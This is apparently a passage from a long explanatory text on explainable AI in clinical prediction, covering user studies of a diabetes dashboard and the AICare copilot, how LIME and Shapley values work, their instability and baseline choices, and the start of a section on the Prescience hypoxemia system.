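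Like Prospector, the dashboard has what-if controls that let a user change a value such as blood sugar and see how the predicted risk changes. Unlike Prospector's sliders, these controls cover only things a patient could influence, such as BMI, waist circumference and physical activity, excluding age and gender. The dashboard also labels its recommendations "easy" or "difficult", and for numerical features it counts a change of up to 10% as easy. Since BMI is proportional to weight, it would label losing 9 kilograms as easy for someone who weighs 90.

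The first test used a clickable mock-up and interviews with 11 health workers, only one of whom had experience in preventing diabetes specifically. Six of them couldn't find out what would happen if the patient's blood sugar were below 6 instead of 7.5, mainly because they didn't realize that parts of the mock-up were interactive. Bhattacharya and colleagues added icons to mark the interactive parts and, at the participants' suggestion, extended the what-if controls to the panel of risk factors.

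They then ran an online study of the working version with 45 health workers and 51 patients with diabetes. The table shows how many answered each type of question correctly.

| Task | Health workers | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the current risk and its trend | 91% | 76% |
| Suggest actions to reduce the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Explain why the predicted risk is high or low | 96% | 88% |
| Compare a patient with recommended ranges and other patients | 73% | 65% |

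The perfect score for suggesting actions doesn't show how much the dashboard helped, because the study had no comparison group without it. A nurse can recommend exercise and a better diet without a dashboard, and in the earlier interviews, most participants relied on their own medical knowledge to suggest actions. In addition, 31% of the health workers and 43% of the patients didn't adequately justify their correct suggestions.

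64% of the health workers and 69% of the patients chose the patient summary as the most actionable panel. They said it helped them see quickly which risk factors needed attention. In the interviews, health workers had preferred it to the recommendations, which one of them considered too general for any particular patient. Several wanted information that the model didn't use, such as diet and current medication.

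This preference is a problem for anyone who wants explanations to reveal how a model works. The patient summary correctly shows that a blood sugar of 7.5 is above the recommended range, but it would look the same if the model ignored blood sugar or gave it the wrong sign. The summary can help a nurse decide what to discuss with the patient, but it is a poor check on the prediction.

In Bhattacharya and colleagues' study, two thirds of the health workers said they would always trust the panel showing the predicted risk, although the model is wrong about one in eleven test patients. Relying on it appropriately would mean trusting it less in some cases than in others, but no task asked participants to spot a wrong prediction. Of the 45 health workers, 44 were positive about using the dashboard in consultations, and many patients said that seeing the risk change with their own values motivated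 them. These are statements of intention, because nobody used the dashboard in their own care or followed its advice during the study. Participants also saw all five panels together, so the effect of the what-if controls can't be separated from that of the other panels.

### AICare in nephrology and obstetrics

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, did include a comparison. Their system, AICare, estimates risk from records of a patient's successive visits. It predicts death within a year for people on dialysis with end-stage kidney disease, and birth before 37 weeks for women pregnant with more than one baby. It draws the risk as a curve over time and lists the features that most influenced the latest prediction. A language model writes a short summary with advice, and a separate view shows how a feature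 relates to risk among other patients.

The 16 participants were doctors, nurses and medical students from three hospital departments in China. Each assessed ten cases from past records, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same patient data. Nine participants used AICare first and seven used it second, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included some cases the model had got wrong.

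The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AICare had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Clinicians | With AICare | Without AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 16 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 0.018 |
| Perceived workload, from 0 to 100 | 16 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 0.023 |
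| Correct assessments | 8 | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.619 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 118 | 113 | 0.774 |

Participants' ratings of their own confidence and workload improved significantly, but their measured accuracy and time did not change significantly. Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy for only eight clinicians, all from one hospital. Each assessed five cases with AICare and five without it, and the group got 29 of 40 assessments right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. This difference is too small to show that AICare helps, but a study this small could easily miss a real benefit or harm. The model was right about eight of the ten cases, so a clinician who copied it would have scored 80% on average, more than the group did with AICare.

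The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. The juniors' decline amounts to two assessments out of 15, so it may well be chance. It would be worrying if a larger study confirmed it, because the juniors also reported feeling more confident with AICare. Zhu and colleagues report average confidence over right and wrong judgements together, so we can't tell whether it rose only when the clinicians were right.

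The comparison also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, because participants had both with AICare and neither without it. A bare risk score might have raised their confidence just as much, as a second opinion often does. Testing this would require a third condition with predictions but no explanations.

Screen recordings, available for nine senior and three junior clinicians, provide some evidence of what clinicians did with the explanations. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for the juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current state 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. They also paged through the list of risk factors about twice as often. All three differences were statistically significant, but with only three juniors, the results depend heavily on who those juniors were.

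Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the model's reasoning while juniors use it to structure their own. The recordings show only where people moved the cursor, so other explanations are possible. For example, a clinician may hover over a point because she can't read it, and several participants complained that the chart was messy or overwhelming. But the interviews support the view that some experienced clinicians were checking the model's reasoning. A chief physician said she compared AICare's evidence with her own line of thought.

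Checking could raise or lower clinicians' trust. One doctor, who usually looked at albumin and potassium, noticed that the model gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this broadened her thinking and would prompt her to consult the literature. Another distrusted the system because it emphasised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, where she thought this contradicted established knowledge. A third reported that the written summary had listed a digestive disease as a risk factor when the patient's record showed no such disease. An obstetrician was sceptical about how the system filled in missing values. A fault of this kind caused the dip in Prospector's glucose curve.

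All the cases came from past records with known outcomes, so the participants' decisions had no effect on any patient's care. AICare has no what-if controls, but Zhu and colleagues plan to add them so that clinicians can adjust a laboratory value and see the risk curve change, as data scientists could with Prospector's sliders in 2016.

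## LIME and the approximation of a classifier around one case

The Slovenian health workers who advised Bhattacharya and colleagues wanted to see only the most important factors behind a prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) lists these factors for any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues presented it in August 2016, three months after Prospector. Both tools alter a case and run the classifier on the altered copies. Prospector shows the resulting scores, while LIME fits a simple model to them and shows that model's weights.

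A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to 1996, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks. A surrogate that is simple enough to read usually can't match a complex classifier on all inputs. LIME's surrogate only has to match it near one case, much as a flat map can be accurate for a town but not for a continent.

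### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first describes the case in interpretable features, which may differ from the features the classifier uses. A text classifier might represent each word as a long list of numbers, but LIME records only whether the word is present. For an image, the interpretable features are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a patient's record, they might be categories or ranges, such as "glucose between 140 and 160". Every interpretable feature is 1 for the case itself and 0 when LIME switches it off.

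LIME then makes perturbed copies of the case. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many features to keep and which ones. A copy of a document is missing some words, and a copy of an image has some superpixels greyed out. The classifier scores every copy.

Copies that resemble the case count for more. If D is the distance between a copy z and the case, the copy's weight is

π(z) = e^(−D² / σ²)

where σ, the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small σ restricts the explanation to the immediate surroundings of the case, and a large one takes in a wider area.

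Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the scores, giving each interpretable feature a weight. The user sees only the K features that a preliminary regression selects. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The general objective is to find the surrogate g that minimises

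L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the classifier, z is a copy in the classifier's own features, and z′ is the same copy in interpretable features. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier near the case, and Ω measures how complex the surrogate is. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for up to K words and to infinity beyond that, which rules out longer explanations. A larger K lets the surrogate follow the classifier more closely but gives the user more to read.

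The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends mainly on how long the classifier takes to score the altered copies of the case. In 2016, using 5,000 copies on a laptop, LIME took less than three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that in this case combined 1,000 decision trees. It took about ten minutes to explain a prediction by Inception, Google's neural network for images.

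### The example patient's surrogate

For the example patient, the interpretable features are "glucose is high" and "BMI is high", and switching one off sets that measurement to normal. Two features give only four possible records, so we can use them all instead of drawing a random sample. Suppose each change halves a record's weight, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2 if D² is the number of changes.

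| Record | Weight | Classifier's prediction | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose, high BMI (the patient) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| High glucose, normal BMI | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Normal glucose, high BMI | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Normal glucose, normal BMI | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

The best linear fit has an intercept of −0.03 and adds 0.50 for high glucose and 0.30 for high BMI. The 0.50 is a weighted average of the effect of high glucose when BMI is high (0.60) and when BMI is normal (0.30). The two records with high BMI have twice the total weight of the other two, so the average is ⅔ × 0.60 + ⅓ × 0.30 = 0.50. The same calculation for BMI gives ⅔ × 0.40 + ⅓ × 0.10 = 0.30.

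A doctor could easily misread these numbers. Normalising the patient's glucose would lower the predicted risk by 0.60, as Prospector's bar shows, not 0.50. Normalising both features would lower it by 0.70, although the weights add up to 0.80. The surrogate also predicts a negative risk for a patient with neither feature, which is impossible. A linear model cannot represent two features that reinforce each other, so it spreads the error over all four records.

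With equal weights for all four records, glucose gets 0.45 and BMI 0.25, and the surrogate predicts 0.73 for the patient. If we instead shrink the weights of the altered records towards zero, glucose approaches 0.60 and BMI 0.40, and the surrogate's prediction approaches the correct 0.80. The choice of neighbourhood therefore changes the explanation even though the patient and the classifier stay the same, and nothing in the classifier determines which neighbourhood is right.

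A wider neighbourhood helps when features matter only in combination. In the earlier model where the risk falls only if both features change, Prospector's ranking gives each feature a score of zero. LIME also tries the record with both features changed, and with the weights in the table it gives each feature 0.23. The user learns that both features matter, but she may wrongly conclude that changing just one of them would lower the risk.

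### Tests with text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which features mattered. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, with each classifier using at most ten words for any review. LIME's explanations contained over 90% of the words the classifiers used. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often did not change the prediction. The test did not check whether LIME gave the words the right weights.

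The next experiment tested whether people could use explanations to choose the better of two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first was the classifier mentioned earlier, which was right on 94% of held-out posts but for poor reasons. For example, it relied on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. The researchers trained the second classifier after manually removing many such words from the training data. It was right on only 88.6% of held-out posts, but it did better on a new collection of 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, where it was right on 69.0% and the first classifier on 57.3%.

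The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents, each with up to six words important to each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. One hundred people did each version of the experiment. They were good at identifying the better classifier in every version, and did better with LIME than with the method that removes one word at a time. They did best when a program selected documents whose explanations together covered many important words with little repetition.

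Anyone who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier, so the explanations were useful here. But no group saw the documents without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the success came from reading the documents. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and didn't notice its serious problems.

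The researchers also asked Mechanical Turk workers to repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each saw ten documents, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each of the ten results to five new workers. A third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work for each final classifier. They removed about 200 words when the program selected the documents. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these words, which suggests they were recognising the same fault.

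This is good evidence that explanations can help people find faults in a model. It is weaker evidence that they can help a doctor with a single patient, because the workers were judging a whole classifier from several cases. The workers also needed no training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, while the importance of a laboratory value is much harder to judge.

### The husky and the wolf

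The best-known example from the paper is a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs they had selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

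They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the superpixels that had counted towards each prediction, and answered the same questions.

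| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers say they built this classifier to be bad to test whether people would detect the fault. The experiment therefore does not show how often ordinary image classifiers depend on the background, or how often LIME would reveal it. The students also saw no sound classifier for comparison, so distrust was always the right response. A student who became more suspicious of every classifier after seeing an explanation would have done as well as one who had learned to recognise bad ones. A test of appropriate reliance would need to include some classifiers or predictions that deserve trust.

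The experiment also had no control group. The students answered the same questions twice about the same ten photographs, so some might have noticed the snow the second time without any help. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to explain the large rise from 12 to 25.

A classifier's reliance on snow is also unusually easy to show with LIME, because snow occupies a definite part of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give a harder case, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no set of superpixels could explain the prediction.

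Explanations can increase trust too. Inception gave a photograph showing an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME showed that the reason for the first label was the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. The paper concludes that this should increase trust in the classifier, even though its top prediction was wrong, because the mistake was reasonable. That may be a fair judgement of the classifier as a whole, but a user who accepted this prediction because its explanation was sensible would be wrong.

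### Physicians' ratings of pneumonia explanations

In *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes* (2019), Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues asked three physicians to assess LIME's explanations. The data came from 2,287 patients with pneumonia in Pittsburgh in the early 1990s. About 11% had a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure or shock, or another severe complication. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict dire outcomes from 41 features, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen.

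The researchers chose 40 test patients, half of whom had a dire outcome. For each, the physicians saw a description of the patient, the actual outcome, the predicted risk and six features from LIME with their weights. They marked whether they agreed with each feature, including its direction and the size of its weight. To discourage automatic agreement, the researchers fabricated 10 of the 40 explanations by replacing the six most important features with the six least important and keeping the original weights. The physicians knew that some explanations were false, but not which ones.

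The table shows the share of features that at least two of the three physicians accepted.

| Patients | Real explanations | Fabricated explanations |
|---|---|---|
| With a dire outcome | 81% | 27% |
| Without a dire outcome | 76% | 77% |
| All | 78% | 52% |

Tajgardoon and colleagues conclude from the overall figures that the physicians could distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones. But the separate figures for the two patient groups support this only for patients who became seriously ill. For the others, the physicians accepted fabricated features as readily as real ones, perhaps because almost any normal finding sounds like a plausible reason for a low risk. Each group had only five fabricated explanations, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that a reassuring explanation is hard to check by its plausibility.

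Most of the disagreement came from one feature, headache. It appeared in all 30 real explanations, although two standard scores for pneumonia severity don't include it. Two of the physicians considered it mildly relevant, and the third considered it irrelevant. When the researchers left headache out of the analysis, agreement with the real explanations rose from 78% to 93%. They suspect that headache predicted the outcome only in the Pittsburgh data. If so, the explanations were most useful where the physicians disagreed with them, because there they showed that the model relied on a pattern that might not hold in another hospital.

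Agreement therefore measures how well an explanation fits medical opinion, not how faithful it is to the model. The researchers could have measured faithfulness too, because a logistic regression shows each feature's contribution directly. They point this out but don't report comparing the explanations with those contributions. They do mention that the prediction of LIME's surrogate doesn't always agree with the main model's.

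The study also included only correct, confident predictions, with a predicted risk above 0.8 or below 0.1. So it can't show whether the explanations would have helped the physicians recognise a wrong prediction, or what the physicians would have done in the uncertain cases where they most need help.

### Why the explanation can change from run to run

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. If a run on the example patient missed the record with normal glucose and high BMI, the surrogate could match the remaining three records exactly with a weight of 0.30 for glucose and 0.40 for BMI, which makes BMI appear more important. If the run missed the record with high glucose and normal BMI instead, glucose would get 0.60 and BMI 0.10. A real run is unlikely to miss one of only four records, but a document with 40 different words has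 about a trillion possible copies, and a sample of 5,000 misses almost all of them.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured this effect by running LIME 100 times on the same case. They created synthetic data with eight features, using a decision tree to divide the cases into six groups. In each group, a different set of three features determined the class. They then trained a random forest on the data and recorded the three features that LIME selected in each run.

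The features LIME selected varied between runs. In several groups, LIME tended to select the features that the tree used to separate the groups, rather than those that determined the class within the group. When the researchers reduced the sampling spread to a tenth around a case in one of these groups, LIME selected the three correct features. The random forest had evidently learned the local rule there, but the default neighbourhood was too wide to show it.

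On real text, the quality of LIME's explanations varied by document. A classifier that distinguished posts about electronics from posts about cryptography was right 92% of the time. For one post, LIME chose the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run, which Zhang and colleagues consider relevant to the subject. For another, most of the words it chose were uninformative. Even the consistent explanation is somewhat suspect, because "Sternlight" looks like a surname, and Ribeiro and colleagues list the names of frequent posters among the clues that don't work outside the newsgroup.

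LIME was stable in a third test, involving COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Zhang and colleagues had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same features, including race and age. Zhang and colleagues consider these explanations trustworthy, but consistency only shows that random sampling has little effect. A method that always uses too wide a neighbourhood will consistently give the wrong local explanation. LIME also explained the random forest rather than COMPAS, and the two may use race differently.

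The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that a method with unstable explanations must be producing some false ones. This is right if two runs with the same settings give a feature different weights, because at most one can be correct for that neighbourhood. If the settings differ, both weights can be correct for different neighbourhoods, as the weights of 0.50 and 0.45 for the example patient's glucose are.

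### Building a surrogate from separate parts

Sokol and colleagues addressed instability soon after Zhang and colleagues did. They argue that people wrongly treat LIME as the only way to build a surrogate, when it is one combination of three separate choices: the interpretable features, the method for sampling copies, and the kind of model to fit. Their framework, bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself"), lets a developer change each choice independently.

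This separation helped them find a cause of the randomness in explanations of tabular data, such as patient records. By default, LIME converts numbers into ranges, so a glucose of 150 might become the interpretable feature "between 140 and 160". LIME then samples copies in terms of ranges, but the classifier needs an actual glucose value for each copy. LIME draws that value at random from the chosen range, so the same set of ranges can lead to different predictions. Sampling actual values first and converting them into ranges afterwards avoids this random draw. The samples must then stay close to the case, because the ranges no longer keep them local.

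Because LIME uses ranges, the weight for "glucose between 140 and 160" compares values inside the range with all values outside it, both higher and lower. A positive weight supports the doctor's belief that this glucose level raises the predicted risk, but she can't tell from it whether to aim for 130 or 100. Prospector's sliders show this directly.

Even with a better order of steps, the sampling remains random. Sokol and colleagues note that the only way to guarantee the same explanation every time is to fix the random seed, the number that determines which copies the computer draws. Fixing the seed is useful for an audit, where two people need to see the same result, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. It also hides changes in the weights that might have warned a user that the explanation is unstable.

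Their framework also allows a decision tree as the surrogate. For the example patient, a tree with four leaves could reproduce all four predictions exactly, including the interaction that the linear model missed. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes trees as a typical alternative to linear surrogates because people can follow a tree's rules. With many features, though, a tree may need so many branches that it becomes as hard to read as the original classifier.

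### LIME's reliability in 2025 and 2026

More than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). The survey covers nearly 50 modified versions of LIME, about 20 of which aim to make the explanations more stable. For example, BayLIME can combine the sampled scores with prior knowledge about the weights, and OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity. DLIME takes its copies from real cases similar to the one being explained.

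It is hard to tell which version of LIME works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the versions, and many papers compare a new version only with the original. Researchers also have no standard set of tests, so they can choose measures that suit their own method. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) concludes that better sampling reduces LIME's instability but doesn't eliminate it.

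A larger sample is the simplest remedy. In *ExpProof* (2025), increasing the number of copies from 300 to 5,000 improved the surrogates' fidelity on every data set, but the variation between cases fell significantly on only one, a set of German credit records. More copies reduce the error due to chance, but a linear model still can't fit a curved function, and the width of the neighbourhood still has to be chosen.

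The kernel width can matter a great deal. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on German credit data with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, then explained its predictions using one kernel width and again using half that width. About 20% of the weights changed sign, so some features that appeared to count in an applicant's favour under one width appeared to count against the same applicant under the other. Nobody knows the true local weights of such a model well enough to say which width is right.

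Amoukou and Brunel also tested a model that uses one of two pairs of features, depending on whether another feature is negative or positive. LIME gave weight to a feature that the model didn't use for the cases being explained, and they show that Shapley values, another way to divide a prediction among the features, do the same. Whether this is an error depends on the explanation's purpose. It would mislead a developer who wants to know what the model computed for one applicant. But someone considering changes to the applicant's data might want to know which features would start to matter if another one changed. Amoukou and Brunel propose a competing method, but the effect of halving the width doesn't depend on whether that method is better.

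A common default for the kernel width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features. Under the weighting formula above, a copy that differs from the case in half of its yes/no features still has 41% of the weight of an identical copy, so the default defines closeness loosely. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compared LIME, using this default, with a method that samples closer to the case and fits a curve instead of a straight line. The new method imitated the classifiers significantly better than LIME on all the data sets. But a curve has no single weight per feature, so the user loses the short list of weights that made LIME attractive.

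In *ABLE*, presented at the conference where LIME first appeared, Lei, Kacker and Kuhn (2026) still gave instability and poor local fidelity as the reasons for proposing another replacement. The severity of these problems varies with the model and the case. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to energy systems. LIME's explanations were very consistent between runs for fault detection, but when a neural network predicted energy use, they varied more for buildings close to the boundary between two types.

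The same paper checks each surrogate with R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. A low R² is a good reason to ignore an explanation, but a high one is less informative. The first surrogate for the example patient has a weighted R² of 0.94, yet it understates by 0.10 the effect of normalising her glucose. A doctor who wants the exact effect can run the classifier once on the altered record.

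## Shapley values and warnings of low blood oxygen during surgery

LIME's weights for the example patient add up to 0.80, although her predicted risk is only 0.70 higher than that of a patient with neither high glucose nor high BMI. Shapley values always add up to the difference they explain. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a sum that several players earn together in a cooperative game. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the difference between the case's prediction and a baseline prediction as the sum to divide.

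### Averaging over every order

Suppose we start from a patient with normal glucose, normal BMI and a risk of 0.10, and give her the example patient's features one at a time. The amount each feature adds to her risk depends on which one we change first.

| Order | Glucose adds | BMI adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, then BMI | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| BMI, then glucose | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
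| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders, so glucose receives 0.45 and BMI 0.25. Each feature gets half of the 0.30 of risk that appears only when both are present.

With more features, many orders lead to the same contribution, because it matters only which features came earlier and not how they were arranged. The usual formula therefore adds up sets of features instead of orders:

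φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and M is the number of features. S runs over every set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features there are six orderings, and feature i comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two, once after each of the other features.

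Shapley values also work for the model in which high glucose or high BMI alone is enough for a risk of 0.80. Whichever feature is added first raises the risk by 0.70 and the other adds nothing, so each gets the average, 0.35. Prospector's ranking gives both features zero.

### The conditions behind the formula

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the sum meets all of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole sum (efficiency).
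- Two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same share (symmetry).
- A feature that never changes the prediction receives nothing (the dummy condition).
- If a model is the sum of two other models, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two (additivity).

The first three are easy to accept. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have considered additivity much harder to accept. Without it, other rules qualify. One such rule divides the sum equally among all the features that have any effect, which would give the example patient's glucose and BMI 0.35 each.

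In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a condition with a more practical meaning, which they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set as before, that feature's share must not fall. The equal division breaks this rule because, in a model that only adds up its effects, weakening the effect of BMI would also reduce the share for glucose.

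### SHAP and TreeExplainer

The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, and 20 features already have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values with less work. One of them, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with different weights for the altered copies. A copy that keeps k of the M features has the weight

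(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With four features, copies that keep one or three features have a weight of 0.25, and copies that keep two have 0.125. A copy that has lost nearly everything therefore counts as much as one that has lost almost nothing, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the case. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the baseline and the case exactly.

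For the example patient, this regression gives an intercept of 0.10 and coefficients of 0.45 for glucose and 0.25 for BMI, which add up to the classifier's prediction of 0.80. But the regression is wrong when only one of the two features is high. It predicts 0.55 for high glucose with normal BMI, where the classifier predicts 0.40, and 0.35 for high BMI with normal glucose, where the classifier predicts 0.20. Shapley values can therefore add up correctly and still be a poor guide to what happens when one feature changes.

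With many features, Kernel SHAP has to sample the copies, so its results vary from run to run as LIME's do. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, avoid this for models built from decision trees. Their TreeExplainer algorithm uses the trees' structure to compute Shapley values exactly, and the time it needs no longer doubles with each added feature. One of their data sets had 333 features for 10,745 visits by patients with kidney disease. They estimate that explaining it by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time, or over three years with interactions between pairs of features included.

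TreeExplainer can report those interactions separately. For the example patient, it would list 0.30 for glucose alone, 0.10 for BMI alone and 0.30 for the two together, matching the model's own table. A doctor could see from these figures that the effects depend on each other, which 0.45 and 0.25 don't show.

An older method for trees, due to Saabas, follows the case from root to leaf and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its branch. This amounts to adding the features in a single order. Suppose the four combinations of glucose and BMI are equally common, so the average prediction is 0.375. If the tree splits on glucose first, glucose gets 0.225 and BMI 0.20. If it splits on BMI first, glucose gets 0.30 and BMI 0.125. The two trees make identical predictions for every patient, so it is hard to justify explaining them differently. TreeExplainer gives glucose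 0.2625 and BMI 0.1625 for both trees.

### The choice of baseline

These last figures differ from 0.45 and 0.25 because they compare the patient with the average prediction instead of with a healthy patient. The table adds a third comparison.

| Baseline | Baseline prediction | Glucose | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with neither feature | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| The average patient | 0.375 | 0.2625 | 0.1625 |
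| A patient with high glucose and normal BMI | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. A doctor in a diabetes clinic, where nearly everyone has high glucose, may want to know why this patient's risk is higher than the other patients'. She can see from the third row that the reason is BMI. The first row would direct her attention to glucose, which does little to distinguish this patient from the others.

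The average also depends on whose records the developers used. If a hospital applies the model to a sicker population and updates the background data, a patient's Shapley values can change even if her record and the model stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes*, a review of models that predict how patients do after a procedure to relieve pressure in the veins of the liver, warns that feature rankings may change when a model moves to another setting. A display of Shapley values should therefore identify the baseline.

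### What it means for a feature to be absent

Computing v(S) requires a prediction for a patient when only some features are known. Two common approaches fill in the rest with values from other patients. The interventional approach draws on patients regardless of the known features, while the conditional approach uses only those who match this patient on them.

The two approaches agree when features are independent but can differ when they are not. Suppose half of all patients have both high glucose and high BMI and the other half have neither, so the average prediction is 0.45.

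| Approach | Prediction if only glucose is known | Prediction if only BMI is known | Share for glucose | Share for BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Conditional | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The interventional shares reflect that the model responds more strongly to glucose. But they depend on its predictions for patients with only one of the two features, and no such patients exist. Prospector's sliders have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this problem by building models that discriminated illegally against real people but behaved fairly on the unrealistic records that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

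The conditional approach avoids testing the model on impossible patients, but it gives BMI as much credit as glucose because each can be inferred from the other. It can even credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Some researchers welcome this because it can expose a model that uses a harmless-looking feature as a stand-in for race. Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical for an unused feature to receive credit. The two sides disagree about whether an explanation should describe the model's calculation or the information available in the data.

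Redundant features cause another problem for the conditional approach. In the population where the four combinations are equally common, suppose we add a feature, "large waist", that always has the same value as "high BMI". The predictions stay the same, but the share for BMI falls from 0.1625 to 0.075. The waist feature also gets 0.075, and glucose rises from 0.2625 to 0.275. So BMI can appear less than half as important only because another feature duplicates it. Frye and colleagues proposed using only orders in which causes come before their effects, which removes the problem if one knows that BMI determines the waist feature. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

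It isn't always obvious whether software computes conditional or interventional Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, but Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent and so computes the interventional version. TreeExplainer offers both.

### Prescience

Anaesthesiologists monitor blood oxygen continuously during an operation, but the monitor shows a drop only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) presented Prescience, a system that warns of a drop in advance and lists the factors behind the warning. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version in 2018. According to the University of Washington, where the team worked, anaesthesiologists had told the developers that a prediction without reasons didn't satisfy them.

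The data came from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Prescience makes an initial prediction before the operation and, during it, predicts whether oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes. The model used during the operation was trained on about 8 million points in time, each described by 3,905 features. It is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case 1,242.

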